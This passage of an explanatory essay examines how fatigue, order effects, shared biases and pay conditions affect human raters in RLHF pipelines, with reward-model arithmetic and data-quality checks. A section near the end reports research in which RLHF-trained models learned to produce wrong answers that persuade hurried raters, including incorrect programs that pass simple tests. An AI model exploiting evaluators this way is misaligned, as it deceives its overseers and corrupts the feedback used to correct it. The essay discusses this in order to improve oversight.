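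The Polish study hints that people might need a lot of unaided practice to keep their skills. After the software arrived, the centres randomly switched it on or off by date, and 47% of the colonoscopies in the analysis were done without it. If the software did cause the decline, working without it nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it. A team that reserves one afternoon a month for coding without AI should therefore test whether its reviewers still catch errors.

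Making people answer for their decisions may also help. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues want to apply this to AI companies through comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. Nobody has yet reported whether such audits lead reviewers to catch more errors, and an engineer could prepare well for the interview while approving routine changes unread.

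## Labelling and RLHF rater pipelines

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater who picks the worse of two answers supplies a training example that makes the model slightly more likely to write such answers, whereas a developer who approves a faulty code change lets one fault through. RLHF combines thousands of raters' choices, so one mistake matters little unless other raters make the same one.

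### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 before releasing ChatGPT, is an old example with an unusually well-documented pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write their own answers to delicate prompts. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This screening weeds out careless raters, but it also favours raters who share the researchers' opinions and possibly their blind spots.

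Under the guidelines, raters producing training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed that priority for the final evaluation. A rater could therefore follow the guidelines perfectly and still produce training labels that conflicted with the standard used to judge the finished model.

The training set for this stage had 33,207 prompts, about four-fifths of them from customers. Raters skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear, and otherwise ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking saves a lot of reading, because a rater who judged those 36 pairs separately would read each answer eight times. But a rater who misunderstands the prompt may get many of the 36 wrong. Pairs from the same prompt were also closely related,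 and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the scores to make the following as small as possible on average, where r_w is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r_l the score of the other:

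loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training on a mistaken choice of B moves the two scores in the wrong direction.

In the last stage, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This stage used no human labels, so no rater was checking the reward model's scores for mistakes.

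InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, which suggests that agreement is not a reliable measure of skill. Most training comparisons had only one rater. Even so, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so RLHF can evidently work with labels that people often disagree about.

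### Pay, time limits and expert raters

How an employer pays raters affects how fast they work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, paid contractors by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, although they had to meet a minimum speed to stay on the project. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, paid its raters $16 an hour and required a university degree.

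Google's raters have described tighter time limits. In September 2025 the Guardian published *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, about people who rate Google's AI answers through the contractor GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters" with specialist knowledge. One rater said the time allowed per task had fallen from about 30 minutes to 15. The workers' accounts contain no comparison of labels made under the two limits, so they can't show how many more mistakes the shorter limit caused.

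Companies increasingly use experts for questions that a generalist can't judge. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* test (2025), 262 physicians helped write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checked answers against the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used scores from similar checklists, called rubrics, to train models. A rubric spares experts from reading every answer. But a badly written criterion affects every answer that the software grades with it, while a rater's slip affects only one comparison or ranking.

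AI feedback replaces some raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

Agreement between people and AI is often the evidence for such a replacement. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), people and GPT-4 chose the better of two texts in 200 pairs. The study measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

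kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.17 between human raters and 0.22 between human raters and GPT-4. If both options are equally popular, this means they agreed on about 59% and 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The study concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human raters. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that was a low standard.

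### Gold items, overlap and second reviews

Gold items are labelling tasks with known answers, mixed in to check a rater's work, much as airports insert fictional weapons into baggage images. Oleson and colleagues (2011), in *Programmatic Gold*, made them automatically by taking correct records and adding the kinds of error that workers tended to miss. Workers who got one wrong received feedback. The method improved the results, took less work than writing each gold item by hand, and made it harder for cheats to memorise the answers.

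Preference comparisons rarely have a known answer unless one option is plainly bad. *HREF* tested 50 candidates on ten easy pairs, required nine correct choices, and eventually used 16 raters. Someone guessing at random would pass this test 1% of the time. A rater who is right on 95% of easy pairs would pass 91% of the time but might still do badly on close calls, which the test doesn't include.

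One way to check raters without knowing the right scores is to damage an item on purpose. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes batches of 100 translations for people to score. Seventy were ordinary machine translations. The other 30 were based on these: damaged copies of ten, exact repeats of ten, and expert human translations corresponding to ten. A careful worker should score a damaged copy lower than the original and a repeat about the same. The same method would suit AI answers, for instance by reversing one fact in an otherwise good reply. However, the checks took up 30% of the work.

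Raters can also learn from gold items. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers who drew boxes around objects in pictures were openly shown some gold items as training, and box accuracy improved by 7%. Hidden gold items are better for measuring raters, since people may take extra care with an item they know is a check.

When no answer is known, a team can have several people label the same item. In the summary project, each rater got 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to find raters who often disagreed with the rest and to show raters where they had disagreed. To detect gradual changes in standards, they also gave raters, in most batches, comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a fixed model. If raters began to choose one kind more often, their standards had probably changed,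 because the summaries came from the same two sources throughout. The researchers found no drift beyond chance variation.

In second-level review, a more experienced person rechecks some of the labels. The researchers did this themselves in the summary project and were hardly more consistent than the raters. They agreed with each other on 73% of the comparisons in one set, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may correct mistakes, but one person may also talk another out of a correct answer. A second reviewer provides better evidence about the first rater if they judge the comparison before seeing that rater's choice.

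Agreement can give a rough estimate of accuracy. If every comparison has a right answer and two raters are each right with probability a, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If raters made mistakes independently, the 72.6% agreement for InstructGPT would mean that they were right about 84% of the time. If they shared some mistakes, their accuracy would be lower, because two people who make the same mistake also agree. And if some comparisons are matters of taste, part of the disagreement isn't error.

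### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three raters judge the same comparison and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If raters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. These raters are right more often than not whichever answer is better, unlike the majorities that missed rare errors in the prevalence studies.

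Majority voting helps slightly less when raters tire on the same items. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time in the first half of a batch and 70% in the second. If they all work in the same order, the majority is right 97.2% of the time in the first half and 78.4% in the second, or 87.8% on average. If each rater gets a separate random order, items get a mix of fresh and tired raters, and the average rises to 89.6%. Items that would otherwise always come in the second half gain more, from 78.4% to 89.6%.

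A shortcut that many raters share does much more damage. Suppose hurried raters tend to choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in a quarter of comparisons. If they are right 35% of the time on those comparisons and 95% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 80%.

| Raters per comparison | Independent mistakes | Shared preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|
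| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 75.0% |

When raters share the shortcut of judging by length, adding more votes makes the majority nearly always right on comparisons where length is a good guide and nearly always wrong on the rest. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal this, because raters who use the same shortcut agree with each other.

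The summary project offers a rough test of whether real raters share mistakes. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers all made mistakes independently, the expected figure would be about 78%, given that the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The raters therefore don't seem to have shared many mistakes that the researchers avoided. Treating the researchers as always right would raise the expected figure to 81% and make shared mistakes look more likely. The comparison can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers had in common.

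Voting also gives good and bad raters equal weight. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, worse than the best rater alone. Statistical models can estimate each rater's accuracy and biases from overlapping labels and weight the votes to match. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues report in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that such models find the correct labels more reliably than majority voting. The models still need some outside check, such as gold items, to detect a mistake that nearly every rater makes.

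### Order effects in crowdsourced labels

Earlier decisions can influence how people label the next item, as they influenced asylum judges and loan officers. Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in existing labels from crowd workers. They tested whether a worker's previous label helped predict the current one after controlling for an expert's answer or, where there was none, the average of many workers' labels.

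Workers tended to alternate between the two possible answers when judging whether one sentence followed from another and when judging which of two events happened earlier. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, giving one answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 16% in the first task and 43% in the second.

The effect went the other way when people scored translations on a 100-point scale. They gave slightly higher scores just after a good translation and lower ones just after a bad one. The effect was strongest among workers whom the quality checks had rejected. Among good workers, it shrank to about a third of its initial size between the first and last third of a batch, whereas fatigue would have made it grow. It probably shrank because these workers were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

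Averaging scores from more workers did not remove the effect. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-quality one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12 because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into noise that averaging can reduce.

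*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) tested for changes over a whole batch, using labels from 908 people in the US who each judged up to 50 tweets, with 15 people judging each tweet. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". This resembles the pattern among radiologists, who recalled fewer women as they read on. But the tweets had no known correct labels, so the study can't show whether people became less accurate or just applied a stricter standard before calling a tweet offensive.

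The evidence for the decline is also weaker than one would expect from 44,550 labels. Each tweet appeared in the same position for everyone who saw it, so differences between tweets could be mistaken for effects of position. The published margins of error are about what one would get by treating every label as independent, even though there were only 3,000 tweets. The decline was statistically significant in only five of ten combinations of screen layout and label, with no clear pattern to which ones. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as a cause but acknowledge that their data can't test this.

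Neither study asked raters to choose between two AI answers. For that task, randomizing which answer appears on the left and giving each rater the items in a different order would take almost no effort. Small batches are another common precaution. The study that compared people with GPT-4 used batches of 20 to prevent fatigue, but didn't test whether smaller batches helped.

### Three raters over ten weeks

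The best recent evidence on labelling over a longer period comes from only three students. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how these students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets between mid-March and late May. After a short training set, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

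Two of the students also gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training set to between 1.7 and 1.9. But even attentive labelling of tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6, given the mix of labels in the finished dataset. A batch with more neutral tweets, or a student who had become readier to choose "neutral", could account for the rest. The same explanations could apply to runs of five or more identical labels, which also became more common.

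The students' labelling speed did not predict agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The largest drop in agreement, between the fourth and fifth batches, came after their speed had levelled off.

The strongest predictor was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet.

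| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret difficult cases alike, and they advise teams to have everyone finish a batch within a fixed period. But the students must have worked in step to stay within a minute of each other on 901 tweets, and they may also have discussed the tweets as they went, although the software hid their labels from one another. If they did, part of the later fall in agreement would reflect a change from joint to independent judgement, and a fixed period would raise the agreement score without making the labels more accurate.

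The later batches also coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. With three people and no independently established correct answers, the study can't separate the effects of tiredness, deadlines and discussion. An experiment could do so by giving raters gold items throughout and randomly choosing which raters work at the same time.

### Random mistakes in a reward model

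Suppose that a share e of labels is flipped at random, so that the record shows the opposite of what a careful rater would have chosen. The chance that the record shows a preference for A is then

P(recorded preference for A) = e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r_A − r_B)

Randomly flipped labels pull every preference towards 50%, but they don't change which answer is ahead unless more than half the labels are wrong. Their main effect is to increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, and two answers are nearly equally good, the flips multiply the difference the model has to detect by 1 − 2e, so it needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data.

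| Share of labels flipped | Recorded preference when the true preference is 80% | Data needed for close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 × |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 × |
| 16% | 70% | 2.2 × |
| 25% | 65% | 4 × |
| 40% | 56% | 25 × |

The 16% row is the rough estimate for InstructGPT's raters. Flipped labels increase the amount of data needed even more when the comparison is less even. When the true preference is 80%, flipping a quarter of the labels means the team needs 5.7 times as much data to estimate the difference in reward equally well.

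The same arithmetic is a reason not to have three people judge every comparison. With 20% of labels flipped, single labels on three different comparisons carry about 1.7 times as much information as one majority label from three people. In its summary project, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. It had raters overlap on only a small share of items, which sacrifices little training data but still lets a team see how much raters disagree. For a test set, where each answer should be right, majority labels are more useful.

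It also helps explain a surprising result from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Dropping labels that raters were unsure of made the reward model worse, and dropping the raters who agreed least with others did not improve it. A label that is right 65% of the time still provides some evidence, though weak. A team may have good reasons to retrain or replace such a rater, but deleting their past labels may not help.

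### Mistakes that point the same way

More labels make a reward model's estimates more precise, but they don't remove a bias that raters share. If raters favour longer answers by an amount b, they prefer the longer of two answers with probability σ(q + b), where σ is the logistic function and q is the longer answer's quality minus the shorter one's. With b at 0.5, they choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If careful raters would choose the longer answer only 40% of the time, these raters choose it 52% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

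Raters don't always prefer longer answers. In *HREF*, a rule that always chose the longer answer matched people's choices 43% of the time on average, while people matched each other 67% of the time. A team should therefore measure any preference for length in its own data before trying to correct it. It can do this by giving raters pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other.

Rater instructions can also introduce bias. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Every rater could have followed that instruction carefully, so neither measuring agreement between raters nor dismissing careless ones would have exposed the problem.

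Working conditions might also shift many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of raters. They base it mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, and they acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who compare AI answers.

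The math in their argument doesn't depend on whether stress is the cause. If 20% of labels come from raters in a changed state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. For two equally good answers, that means 53% instead of 50%, a reward difference of about 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge that difference, so a 3-point shift in the labels may matter even if it looks negligible. If training reached the ideal solution, the odds of the favoured answer would rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. OpenAI's summary project used a λ of 0.05, which would raise the odds elevenfold. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and the bias would have to recur across many prompts to change a model's general behaviour.

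Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a workload may also have similar moods and habits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within a group is 0.1, the number of raters that the sample is effectively worth is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = about 48

The correlation leaves the average bias unchanged but makes it much harder to measure. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement for RLHF raters. A company could estimate it from labels that record who the rater was and when they made the judgment. It could also check whether raters' choices change after a run of distressing prompts, after controlling for the subject of the current prompt and changes in the guidelines.

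### Answers that persuade hurried raters

The rater mistakes discussed so far have nothing to do with the model, but RLHF can also reward a model for exploiting mistakes. If the rater can't tell an answer that only looks right from one that is right, both earn the same reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the exploitation of errors in human judgement among the method's possible pitfalls.

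In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct. After RLHF, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed the simple tests that people tried.

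The models were small by today's standards, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often current models mislead their raters. But the experiment shows that a rater's hit rate can fall without the rater becoming more tired or careless, because the errors have become harder to see. A team that keeps the same gold items throughout training would miss this decline. It needs new ones made from the latest model's mistakes, as identified by someone with more time or with the correct answer.

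### AI help for raters

Since raters have so little time, an AI system might find errors for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors created training examples with known errors by inserting subtle bugs into model-written code and describing each bug as if they had just found it.

For errors that models had made by themselves, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time, and CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

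Newer AI reviewers still raise false alarms. In a 2026 experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, a language model reviewer often rejected correct recommendations. Raters using such a reviewer might mark down good answers, and training would then discourage the model being trained from writing them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI each check whether statements in AI answers were true. They used the AI's rating when its confidence was high and a person's rating otherwise, which is a simple form of learning to defer. This gave better results than relying on either alone.

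An AI assistant made the people more accurate still, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and other evidence. Raters who see only evidence still have to reach their own conclusion, so they have a chance of noticing when the assistant has misread a source.

Showing every rater the same verdict also risks creating the shared mistakes that voting can't correct. If the assistant is wrong about a comparison and each rater follows it 70% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong 78% of the time. Ordinary gold items may not reveal the problem, because the assistant will get most of them right and raters who copy it will score well. Some gold items should therefore be ones the assistant is known to get wrong. A team could also hide the assistant from a random share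 of raters and compare their choices with those of raters who can see it.
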